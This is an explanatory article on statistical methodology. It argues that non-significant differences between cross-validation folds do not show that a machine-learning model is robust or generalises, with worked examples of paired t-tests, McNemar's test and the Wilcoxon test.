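# Why non-significant differences between cross-validation folds do not establish that a machine-learning model is robust or generalises

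## What is cross-validation, and what is being claimed when its folds do not differ significantly?

Cross-validation is a method for estimating how well a machine-learning procedure will predict cases it was not trained on. A researcher splits one dataset into several parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. Each round gives a score, such as the percentage of correct answers. Some researchers then run a significance test on the scores, find no significant difference between the parts, and conclude that their model is robust or will generalise.

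That conclusion may be true of a given model, but the test does not establish it. To see why, it helps to look first at exactly what the scores measure.

### Five folds and five models

Suppose a hospital has 500 labelled photographs of skin, some showing a disease and some not, and a researcher wants a classifier that tells them apart. In k-fold cross-validation the researcher picks a number k, here 5, and works as follows:

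1. Shuffle the photographs and deal them into five folds of 100. A fold is one of the k non-overlapping parts of the dataset.
2. Put fold 1 aside and train a classifier on the 400 photographs in folds 2 to 5.
3. Have that classifier label the 100 photographs in fold 1, and record the share it gets right.
4. Start again with an untrained classifier, putting fold 2 aside this time, and carry on until fold 5 has had its turn.
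5. Average the five scores.

Suppose the fold scores are 88%, 91%, 86%, 90% and 85% (invented numbers). Their mean is 88%, the same as the accuracy from pooling all the folds, 440 right answers out of 500. The mean and the pooled score always agree for accuracy when the folds are equal in size. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning* that the two can differ for a nonlinear measure such as the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that were correct.

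The procedure produces five classifiers. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes them as different models, fitted to distinct but partly overlapping training sets and tested on parts of the data that do not overlap. In the example, any two training sets share 300 of their 400 photographs. A researcher who is happy with the scores will often train a sixth model on all 500 photographs and use that one. Nobody has tested this sixth model, because no photographs remain to test it on.

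So whose accuracy is the 88%? The answer depends on a distinction that everyday talk of "the model" hides. A fitted model is one trained predictor. A learning algorithm is the procedure that produces a different fitted model from each training set. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate the question of how good an algorithm is from the question of how good one of its fitted models is. Write $\ell$ for the loss on one case (for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), $\mathcal{A}$ for the algorithm and $\hat f_n$ for the model it fits to n training cases from a population P. The two quantities are then

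$$R_P(\hat f_n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f_n(X),Y)\mid \hat f_n\big] \quad\text{and}\quad R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_P(\hat f_n)\big].$$

The left-hand quantity is the expected loss of one fitted model on a new case, and the right-hand quantity is the average of that expected loss over all training sets of size n that could be drawn from the population. The claim "logistic regression performs well on this problem" is about the algorithm, but Luo and Barber observe that the evidence offered for such a claim is often a test of a single fitted model.

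Cross-validation estimates the average error of the models an algorithm would produce from different training sets, more than the error of the particular model fitted. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear equation, under the usual assumption of normal noise with constant variance. Once the inputs are fixed, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted equation. The true error of the fitted model depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. So, for given inputs, a good cross-validation result is no evidence that this particular fit is better or worse than usual. The proof covers only the linear case, though earlier researchers had noticed that cross-validation tracks the error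 of the fitted model only weakly. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) takes the same view and adds that the estimate applies to models trained on the smaller sets that remain after a fold is held out.

The 88% is an estimate of the average accuracy this algorithm would reach over many training sets of 400 photographs from the same population. It is a reasonable guide to the sixth model's accuracy, but not a direct measurement of it. The estimate is probably slightly low for that model, which was trained on 100 more photographs.

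The cross-validation estimate is also less certain than it looks. Luo and Barber prove that any black-box test, which only runs the algorithm and observes the results, is fundamentally limited in what it can infer about the algorithm's average loss unless the dataset is many times larger than the training size of interest. Here the dataset is only 1.25 times the training size. Testing a single fitted model is easy by comparison, if enough data has been held out.

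### Consistency, generalisation and robustness

Researchers who report similar fold scores tend to choose approving words for them loosely, and those words can refer to at least three separate claims.

Consistency across folds means that a model's scores are similar on each fold of one dataset. In the example, the scores lie between 85% and 91%, and readers can judge from the list whether they are similar enough.

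Generalisation means performance on new cases from the population that the dataset came from, which in this example means the next patients at the same hospital, photographed in the same way. If the 500 photographs are a fair sample of that population, cross-validation provides evidence of generalisation, mainly through the mean score. Five scores of 62% would be more consistent than the five in the example, but they would be evidence of worse performance on new patients.

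Robustness means performance that holds up when conditions change, such as a new hospital, camera, period or group of people. Shuffling one hospital's photographs into folds changes none of these conditions, so every fold tests the classifier under the same conditions it was trained in. Baygin and colleagues argue that data from several medical centres cannot support a claim about a new centre unless the researcher holds whole centres out of training. They also warn that an estimate can be stable and still measure performance on the wrong task.

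Researchers sometimes infer robustness or generalisation from similar fold scores without any significance test. *PalmNeXt*, a study of pest detection in date-palm leaves, reports accuracies from 84.50% to 89.33% over five folds and describes this as "stable generalization". *MedicalRec* (2026) treats the smallest fluctuation between folds as a sign of good generalisability. *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis* takes a low standard deviation across five folds as confirmation of both robustness and generalisation. Adding a p-value makes the same inference look more rigorous.

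### The vocabulary of significance testing

For example, a classifier that has to choose between two equally common classes might get 58 of 100 test items right. The researcher wants to know whether it does better than guessing.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a significance test tries to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. When two folds are compared, it is that their expected scores are equal. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A guesser gets 58 or more right, or 42 or fewer, about 13% of the time, so p is 0.13. The *significance level* is a cut-off that researchers fix in advance, conventionally 0.05. This p-value is above 0.05, so the result is "not significant".

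The test's *false positive rate* is how often it gives a significant result when there is no difference. With 100 items, only scores of at least 61 or at most 39 are significant at the 0.05 level, and a classifier that guesses gets such a score about 3.5% of the time. The test's *power* is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. If the classifier's true accuracy were 60%, ten points better than guessing, the test would give a significant result only about 46% of the time.

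A *confidence interval* is the range of true values that the test would not reject. For 58 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to about 68%. The 95% means that over many studies in which all the assumptions held, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

Those assumptions matter more than the textbook definitions suggest. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value measures how well the data fit the entire statistical model behind the test, not just the null hypothesis. If another part of that model is wrong, the p-value can be small or large for reasons unrelated to the null hypothesis.

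### What a p-value above 0.05 means

Getting 58 answers right out of 100 does not show that a classifier is guessing. The result is compatible with guessing (a true accuracy of 50%), but it is about equally compatible with a true accuracy of 66%, and 58% fits it best. More generally, Greenland and colleagues explain that p above 0.05 means the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions, and that the same data would also not be unusual under many other hypotheses. Any p-value below 1 implies that some other hypothesis fits the data better than the null.

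"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a slogan among medical statisticians and the title of a short note by Altman and Bland (1995). Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A power calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. With so few, it had a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile existed, which is no better than the false-positive rate of a test at the usual significance level. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

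Repeated non-significant results do not necessarily show that there is no effect. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, because the individual trials were too small to detect it reliably, but the combined data showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. Someone who counted only the significant results could easily have dismissed a treatment that saved lives.

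A non-significant result can therefore arise either because no meaningful difference exists or because one exists but the data are too few or too variable to reveal it, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond "non-significant" results*. A reader cannot tell which is the case from the p-value alone.

Machine-learning researchers who read a non-significant difference between fold scores as no difference are making a mistake that is very common in other fields, although statisticians have long agreed that it is a mistake. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding interpreted it as showing no effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of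 p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians understand such results. In the studies that asked about a non-significant finding in a clinical vignette, between 33% and 59.6% of respondents chose the right interpretation. Presentation makes some difference. In Australian research that they cite, 39% of students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

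### The chain of inference

Applied to cross-validation, the argument usually takes up a single sentence. Written out, it has four steps:

1. The fold scores do not differ significantly.
2. So the fold scores are equal.
3. So the model is stable.
4. So the model will work on new data.

Some published papers argue this way. Zhao, Lyu and Zhang (2025), in *Can deep learning technology really recognize Mpox?*, use p above 0.05 between folds as their criterion for good robustness. *DC-AL GAN* (2019), a paper on brain-tumour images, concludes from p-values above 0.05 that its system "is stable", although it compares whole runs with 5, 10 and 20 folds rather than individual folds.

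Each "so" needs its own support. Altman and Bland describe the error of moving from "not significantly different" to "equal". To support that step, a researcher would have to say beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. If the data cannot rule that out, the researcher should leave the question open. *Synthesis of Ovarian Cancer Multi-Omics Datasets* (2026) is a good example. It lists the differences between models on each of three folds, notes that the training sets overlap, and states that the differences establish neither significant superiority nor equivalence.

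Even if the scores really are equal, it is still a stretch to call the model stable, because the scores come from five fitted models, any two of which shared three-quarters of their training data. Equal scores are evidence about how the learning algorithm responds to a modest change in training data, and only about its effect on one number. A classifier that misses 12 diseased patients in a fold of 100 and one that raises 12 false alarms in another fold of 100 both score 88%, but a doctor would not regard them as interchangeable. A claim of stability therefore has to specify what stays the same and under which change.

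A classifier can perform consistently across folds and still be useless. If 80 of the 100 photographs in every fold show healthy skin, a classifier that always answers "healthy" scores exactly 80% on each fold. No test will find a difference between its folds, but it will never detect a case of the disease. Even a classifier that has learned to recognise the disease may not work at a second hospital, because the photographs in all five folds came from one hospital, and the second may have different patients and cameras. To find out, the researcher has to collect photographs there.

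## How do paired t-tests and McNemar's test compare models, folds and datasets?

Suppose the researcher with the 500 skin photographs tries a second learning algorithm. The classifiers from the first, algorithm A, scored 88%, 91%, 86%, 90% and 85% on the five folds. Algorithm B, trained and tested on the same folds, scores 85%, 90%, 82%, 91% and 82%. A's mean is 88% and B's is 86%, and the researcher wants to know whether chance could explain the difference. Several tests address questions like this, and one observation may be a fold, a single photograph or a whole dataset, depending on the test.

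### The paired t-test

The paired t-test uses only the difference between the two scores in each fold, here 3, 1, 4, −1 and 3 points. With $d_i$ for the difference in fold i, $\bar d$ for the mean difference and k for the number of folds, the formula is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{k}},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

The mean difference is 2. The five differences deviate from it by 1, −1, 2, −3 and 1, and the squares of these deviations add up to 16. Dividing by k − 1 = 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation s of 2. The denominator of the fraction, called the standard error, estimates how much the mean difference would vary by chance. It is 2/√5, or 0.89 points, so t = 2.24.

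If the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold, t follows the t distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. A value at least as far from zero as 2.24 then occurs about 9% of the time, so p is about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, where 2.78 is the cut-off for 4 degrees of freedom. This gives an interval from −0.5 to 4.5 points.

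Pairing helps because some folds are harder than others for both algorithms. A and B both did badly on folds 3 and 5, and subtracting one score from the other within each fold removes most of that shared difficulty. A two-sample t-test on the same ten scores, which ignores the pairing, has a standard error of 2.24 points instead of the paired test's 0.89, and its p-value is about 0.40.

The test makes these assumptions:

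- In each fold, both algorithms learn from the same training items and face the same test items.
- The differences are independent of one another.
- The differences all come from one distribution, which is roughly normal (bell-shaped). Nobody can check this with five values.
- A difference of one point means the same thing in every fold.

Cross-validation breaks the second assumption because the training sets overlap. This usually makes the calculated standard error too small, so an interval that accounted for the overlap would probably be wider than −0.5 to 4.5.

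The observations in a paired t-test can be individual test items as well as folds. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), for instance, compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, using paired t-tests on translation scores, with one pair of scores per sentence. This works when each item receives a graded score. McNemar's test is the usual choice when items are marked only right or wrong.

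### McNemar's test

McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) gave formulas for comparing two percentages that come from the same people or items. In machine learning, the items are test cases and the percentages are two models' accuracies.

Suppose the researcher now has a larger collection of photographs, holds out 200 of them, trains A and B once each on the rest, and tests both fitted models on the 200. The results might be:

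| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 165 | 9 |
| **A wrong** | 3 | 23 |

Model A gets 174 photographs right (87%) and model B gets 168 right (84%). They are both right or both wrong on 188 photographs, so these favour neither model. McNemar's test uses only the other 12, the discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models have the same expected accuracy, each discordant item is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates the probability that 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed 9 to 3.

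With b and c for the two discordant counts, the exact form of the test answers that directly:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, of which 299 have three heads or fewer. Doubling 299/4,096 to include the outcomes with three tails or fewer gives p = 0.146.

The older form compares a single number with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom:

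$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}\qquad\text{or, with a continuity correction,}\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

The correction adjusts for using the continuous chi-square distribution with whole-number counts. Here it lowers the statistic from 36/12 = 3 (p = 0.083) to 25/12 = 2.08 (p = 0.149).

The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, which is 6/200 or 3 percentage points. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives its standard error as √(b + c)/n, which is 1.73 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. This simple interval has known weaknesses, and *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* lists several replacements, but it is close enough to show the scale of the uncertainty.

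McNemar's p-value cannot be calculated from the two accuracies alone. Scores of 87% and 84% on 200 photographs could come from a 6 to 0 split in the photographs that only one model got right, with p = 0.03, or from a 26 to 20 split, with p about 0.46. A six-photograph lead is weaker evidence of a difference when the models disagree more often, so a paper that reports a McNemar p-value should give both discordant counts. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the name "fixes" for cases that a new method gets right and the old one got wrong, and "breaks" for the reverse.

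### Choosing a version of the test

The choice between these versions can determine whether a result is significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the treatment responses of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, before and after a further course of therapy. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and six lost one. The uncorrected chi-square test gives p = 0.033 and the exact test gives p = 0.053.

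Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false positive rates of four versions of McNemar's test at the 0.05 significance level, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0% and the corrected chi-square test 1.9%, both far below the allowed 5%. The uncorrected chi-square test averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the 9-to-3 example, the mid-p value is 0.146 − 0.054 = 0.092.

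The low false positive rate of these tests reduces their power. In one set of comparisons where the two success rates differed by 25 percentage points, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average to reach 80% power, while the uncorrected test needed 42. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact or the corrected version in any situation. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for medical AI, notes that the mid-p version is often preferred for small and moderate samples.

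Machine-learning researchers still use the two versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected chi-square test. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) follows the common rule of using the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the corrected chi-square test otherwise. Both tests are cautious, which makes it harder to show that one model is better. They are therefore defensible when a researcher wants to show a difference, but they also make a non-significant result easier to get when the researcher hopes to find none.

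### What McNemar's test leaves out

McNemar's test compares two fitted models. Whether that is the right comparison depends on how the result will be used, and Dietterich gives an example of each case. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells will build one classifier into it, so the company needs to know which fitted model is more accurate. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter needs to know which learning algorithm is better, because the filter will learn separately from each customer's mail.

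McNemar's test suits the first company, but Dietterich describes two shortcomings for the second. First, the researcher trains each algorithm only once, so the test cannot measure how much the result would change with different training data or, for a neural network, different random starting weights. Second, both algorithms learn from fewer items than the researcher has, because some are held out for testing. Nadeau and Bengio make the first criticism of most significance tests in the machine-learning literature. Dietterich still recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that are impractical to train more than once. Of the five tests he compared, it was the only one for that situation with an acceptable false positive rate.

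In the skin example, the interval of −0.4 to 6.4 points applies to these two trained classifiers on new photographs from the same source. If the researcher retrained both algorithms on a fresh collection, the lead could change by more than the interval indicates.

The test also assumes that the items are independent. Ten photographs of one patient's arm are not independent, because a model that misreads one will probably misread others. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) compares language models on 304 database queries under many conditions. It deals with the same problem by resampling whole queries when it calculates confidence intervals, because treating each row of results as a separate observation would understate the uncertainty.

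Pooling cross-validation folds breaks the independence assumption in a less obvious way. After five-fold cross-validation, every item in the dataset has one prediction from each algorithm, so a researcher with 1,000 items can fill in a McNemar table with all 1,000 instead of the 200 in a single fold. But those predictions come from five pairs of fitted models. The 200 items in one fold share a pair, so if one of those models turned out badly, it will add a cluster of errors to the table. The pairs are also related because their training sets overlap.

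Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, compared a neural network with four older methods on 1,000 patient records, using five folds, and applied McNemar's test to the pooled predictions. Random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right where the network was wrong on 13 records, and the reverse happened once (p = 0.0018). For gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the counts were 12 and 6 (p = 0.238). They state that overlap between the training sets violates the test's independence assumption and can exaggerate significance, so they treat the p-values as exploratory. They propose running the test once on 150 held-out records, or using a test designed for overlapping training sets.

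The paper is not always that cautious. One passage calls the random forest's advantage "statistically reliable", and the abstract describes the network as "statistically comparable" to gradient boosting. Even if the pooled test were valid, it would not show that the network and gradient boosting are comparable. Gradient boosting leads by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 1.4 (author's own calculation from the published counts, treating all 1,000 records as independent). That interval includes the random forest's lead of 1.2 points, which the paper treats as a real advantage.

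### The Wilcoxon test and many datasets

The developer of a new learning algorithm often wants to show that it works better in general, and so tests it against a rival on a dozen or more datasets. Each dataset then naturally counts as one observation. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out that the overlap between folds does not raise the false positive rate here, because cross-validation only produces one score per algorithm on each dataset, and the test measures variation between datasets, which are independent.

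A paired t-test can compare models across datasets, but Demšar sees three problems with it. It treats a two-point gain on an easy dataset as equal to a two-point gain on a hard one. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it requires the differences to be roughly normal, which can't be checked with so few. A single extreme result can also distort the test.

He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks:

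1. Subtract one algorithm's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Ignore the signs and rank the differences from smallest to largest. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which the first algorithm won, and separately those on which the second won. Split the ranks of any zero differences evenly between the two sums.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values. If the algorithms perform equally well, the two sums should be similar, so a very small one is evidence of a difference.

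In an example, Demšar compares the AUC of two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. One version of C4.5 used a fixed minimum number of cases at the end of a branch, and the other tuned that minimum. Demšar ranks the differences in AUC by size, ignoring their sign. The two versions tied on two datasets, which share ranks 1 and 2 and get 1.5 each; one tie counts for tuning and the other against it. The next smallest differences, +0.005 and −0.005, share ranks 3 and 4 and get 3.5 each. The largest, +0.063 on a dataset about lymph-node disease, has rank 14. The ranks in favour of tuning add up to 93 and those against it to 12. With 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so Demšar rejects the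 null hypothesis.

A paired t-test on the same 14 differences also finds a significant result, with p about 0.01. But suppose tuning had gained 0.300 on the lymph-node dataset instead of 0.063. That is stronger evidence for tuning, if anything, yet the t-test's p-value rises to about 0.15, because one extreme value inflates the standard deviation more than it raises the mean. The Wilcoxon result stays exactly the same, since the largest difference still has rank 14. (These t-test figures are the author's own calculations from Demšar's published differences, treating the 14 datasets as independent.)

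Researchers also apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to folds. In the skin example, the ranks of the five fold differences add up to 13.5 in favour of A and 1.5 in favour of B, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.19. The test does not require normally distributed differences, but it does not correct for the dependence between folds, and with only five pairs its two-sided p-value can never be as low as 0.05.

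Some researchers test each dataset separately and count only the significant wins, treating the rest as ties, reasoning that non-significant wins may be luck. Demšar objects with a hypothetical case in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of those wins, but not plausibly all 1,000. A researcher who counts only significant wins would still report no difference. The trials of clot-dissolving drugs that Altman and Bland describe are a real example of the same mistake.

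Oh (2026) writes in *Position*, a paper about claims that a model is the best in its field, that the Wilcoxon test is still a standard recommendation for comparing two models. Such claims usually rest on an average score across tasks, but a model can have the best average while losing on most tasks. Oh examined the leading models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks: whether its lead was large relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if a fifth of the tasks were removed.

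### Does a non-significant result support equal performance?

Zhou, Xin and Li (2023), in *A diabetes prediction model based on Boruta feature selection and ensemble learning*, use McNemar's test to compare their model with six others. They write that when the p-value is above the significance level, "the hypothesis of equal performance of the two models is supported".

The worked examples show why that is wrong. With p at 0.15, the McNemar example would count as support for equal performance, yet its interval of −0.4 to 6.4 points contains both zero and a 6-point lead for model A. The data fit these two values about equally well, as with the classifier that got 58 answers right out of 100. The t-test interval of −0.5 to 4.5 points likewise includes a 4-point lead.

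The p-value also does not show how large a difference the data have ruled out. Suppose the 12 discordant photographs had come from a test set of 2,000 instead of 200, still split 9 to 3. The p-value would be the same, because the test ignores the items on which the models agree. But the difference in accuracy would be 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.64. The researcher could then reasonably say that the two fitted models are nearly equal in accuracy, which the result from 200 photographs does not justify.

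Zhou and colleagues' own results show how far the rule can mislead. They ran the test separately in each of ten folds, with an unusual significance level of 0.08. In the comparison with a decision tree, the p-value was above 0.08 in five folds, so by their rule equal performance "is supported" in half of the tests. Yet the decision tree averaged 89.6% accuracy over the ten folds, while their model averaged 98.1%.

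In two of those five folds, the p-value was 0.125, which the exact test gives for a split of 4 to 0 or 6 to 1. One model must therefore have led by four or five of the roughly 51 patients in each fold, or about 8 to 10 percentage points (author's own calculation, assuming the exact test and equal folds of the 514 patients used). That is close to the average gap between the two models, but the folds were too small for the test to detect it reliably.

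The same interpretation appears in teaching material. *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using H2OML*, a tutorial from the statistical software maker Stata, compares gradient boosting with a random forest on 431 employee records. The discordant counts are 22 and 17, and the exact p-value is 0.52, which the tutorial describes as "suggesting no performance difference". The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about −1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, where positive values favour gradient boosting (author's own calculation from those counts, treating the records as independent).

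A second problem with the tutorial is that it introduces the test as a check on error rates of 18.8% and 24.1% (81 and 104 errors) but applies it to a table with 80 and 85 errors. The test therefore used different predictions from the ones behind the 24.1%, so its result has little bearing on the gap of more than five percentage points between those rates.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) handles non-significant results better. It makes 48 comparisons between AI models and people at spotting faults in recorded conversations, each using at most eight clips. Only two are significant under McNemar's exact test. In some of the others, every discordant clip favoured the same judge, but there were too few such clips for significance at the 0.05 level. The paper describes those results as underpowered and does not take them as evidence that the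 judges perform equally well.

### Which test fits which comparison

All the tests so far need pairs. Scores from two different sets of items do not form pairs, and for those the researcher can use a test for two independent proportions. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on two sets of n items each, and $\bar p$ for their average, it calculates

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

and compares the result with the normal curve. Dietterich warns against this test for two models on the same test set, because their errors are not independent. It is suitable when the items really are different, but then it has no shared difficulty to remove and so is less precise. If the 87% and 84% had come from two separate sets of 200 photographs, p would be about 0.39 and the interval would run from about −3.9 to 9.9 points, twice as wide as the paired one.

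| Comparison | Unit of analysis | Paired? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models on one test set | Test item | Yes | McNemar's test for right or wrong answers; paired t-test for graded scores |
| Two models on the same folds | Difference between the two scores in a fold | Yes | Paired t-test, in a version corrected for overlapping training sets |
| Two models over many datasets | Dataset | Yes | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
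| One model on two folds | Test item | No | Test for two independent proportions, as an approximation, because each fold tests a different fitted model and the training sets overlap |
| One model on two datasets | Test item | No | Test for two independent proportions |

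## What can a test between the folds of a single model show?

Suppose the researcher with the 500 skin photographs has only algorithm A, which scored 88%, 91%, 86%, 90% and 85% on the five folds. The usual tests for comparing two models are poorly suited to testing whether the folds differ from one another.

### Looking for a test that fits

The best fold, fold 2, scored 91%, and the worst, fold 5, scored 85%. A t-test compares a difference with the variation among repeated measurements on each side, but each of these folds has only one score. The formula for the standard deviation of a single score gives zero divided by zero, so t is undefined.

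The researcher could try to get more measurements by retraining on the same split, say 20 times per fold with different random starting weights. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, a study of how repeated splitting makes benchmark scores more precise, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) explain that retraining averages away the errors that change from one fit to the next, but not the effect of which items happen to be in the test set. If the algorithm has no randomness, all 20 scores for a fold will be identical. Otherwise, enough retraining will make almost any two folds differ significantly, because one of them will contain slightly harder photographs.

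McNemar's test fails for another reason: it needs both models to face the same items, and two folds never share one.

What remains is to treat the photographs in each fold as a separate group and compare the shares of right answers. For two folds, the test for two independent proportions does this. For all k folds at once, there is a chi-square test. With $p_i$ for the accuracy on fold i, $\bar p$ for the mean accuracy and n for the number of items in each fold, it calculates

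$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(p_i-\bar p)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$$

and compares the result with the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

Folds 2 and 5 differ by 6 points, with p about 0.19 and a 95% interval from about −3 to 15 points. Over all five folds, the squared deviations from the mean of 88 are 0, 9, 4, 4 and 9, which add up to 26. Dividing 26 by 88 × 12/100 = 10.56 gives a χ² of 2.46, and with 4 degrees of freedom p is about 0.65. Both p-values are approximate because the training sets overlap.

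### Random folds have equal expected scores by design

The null hypothesis here is that the folds have equal expected scores, and the researcher made that true by shuffling the photographs. The p-value of 0.65 is therefore not evidence of robustness, though some researchers would take it that way.

A random shuffle might put one set of 100 photographs in fold 1 and another set in fold 2. An equally probable shuffle swaps the two sets and leaves everything else alone. The model tested on each set is still trained on the same photographs as before, so the two scores swap as well. Scores of 91% on fold 1 and 85% on fold 2 are therefore as probable as 85% on fold 1 and 91% on fold 2. The same reasoning applies to any pair of folds and any pair of scores. Statisticians call such folds exchangeable, and they must all have the same expected score.

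The argument assumes folds of equal size and the same training procedure in every round, but nothing about the model. The expected scores will be equal even if the dataset is biased and the algorithm is useless. Eve and colleagues use the same property in their analysis of repeated random splits, whose scores share one expected value although they are not independent.

A classifier that tosses a coin for every photograph satisfies the null hypothesis that accuracy is the same in every fold. With five folds of 100 photographs, the chi-square test will be significant in about 5% of its runs. In the other 95%, the classifier will be judged robust if a non-significant result is taken as evidence of robustness. A classifier with 95% accuracy and stable training will get a non-significant result about as often, so the result can't distinguish between the two.

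Eve and colleagues trained ViT-B/16, an image classifier, to recognise cancer in tissue scans, using settings under which it learned little. Its accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% on a task with two equally common classes. It often gave nearly every image the same answer, so its accuracy followed the share of that class in the test set. When they fixed the mix of classes in every split, the variance of its accuracy on a single split halved, but the network was no better at finding cancer.

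### The same dispute in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have objected to a very similar test for decades. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. The published report normally includes a table of the groups' characteristics before treatment, such as age and blood pressure, and some researchers add a p-value to each row to show that the groups were comparable.

In a 1985 passage quoted in *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, Altman called testing for baseline differences between randomised groups "clearly absurd". The test calculates how probable a difference would be if chance had produced it, when we already know that chance did. Senn (1994), in *Testing for baseline balance in clinical trials*, called such tests "philosophically unsound, of no practical value and potentially misleading". The current guideline for reporting randomised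 trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, tells researchers not to report them and recommends judging an imbalance by its size and by how strongly the characteristic predicts the outcome.

Even so, researchers have continued to test for baseline differences. *Testing for baseline differences in randomized controlled trials* found that 38.2% of the trials published in four leading medical journals in the first half of 2007 reported such tests. *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy* found the practice common in 101 journals of anaesthesiology and pain medicine, with no decline over time.

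Assigning photographs to folds at random makes the folds equal in expectation, just as random assignment does for groups of patients. A test between the folds therefore has the same weakness as a test between those groups, because a non-significant result cannot make them any more equal in expectation.

Such a test has one legitimate use, which is to detect faults in how the data were split into folds. In *The Perils of Balance Testing in Experimental Design*, Mutz and Pemantle (2019) accept that balance tests can be an important tool when random assignment has gone wrong, though they object to them when it has not. The equivalent fault in cross-validation would be a program that failed to shuffle the data, so that fold 1 held the oldest photographs and fold 5 the newest. A tiny p-value would be a good reason to look for such a fault. A large one would be evidence about the shuffling, not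 the classifier, and the researcher could check the shuffling more directly by reading the code.

### Two reasons why fold scores differ

The comparison with clinical trials is inexact because patients' ages are fixed before the trial begins, whereas each fold score comes from a classifier trained on its own training set. The five classifiers will differ at least slightly in accuracy on new photographs. Exchangeability means only that nobody can predict from the fold numbers which will be more accurate.

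People can therefore confuse two null hypotheses. One is that the folds have equal expected scores, which random splitting guarantees. The other is that the five fitted models have exactly equal true accuracy, which is almost certainly false for any algorithm that responds to its training data, so the important question is how much the models differ.

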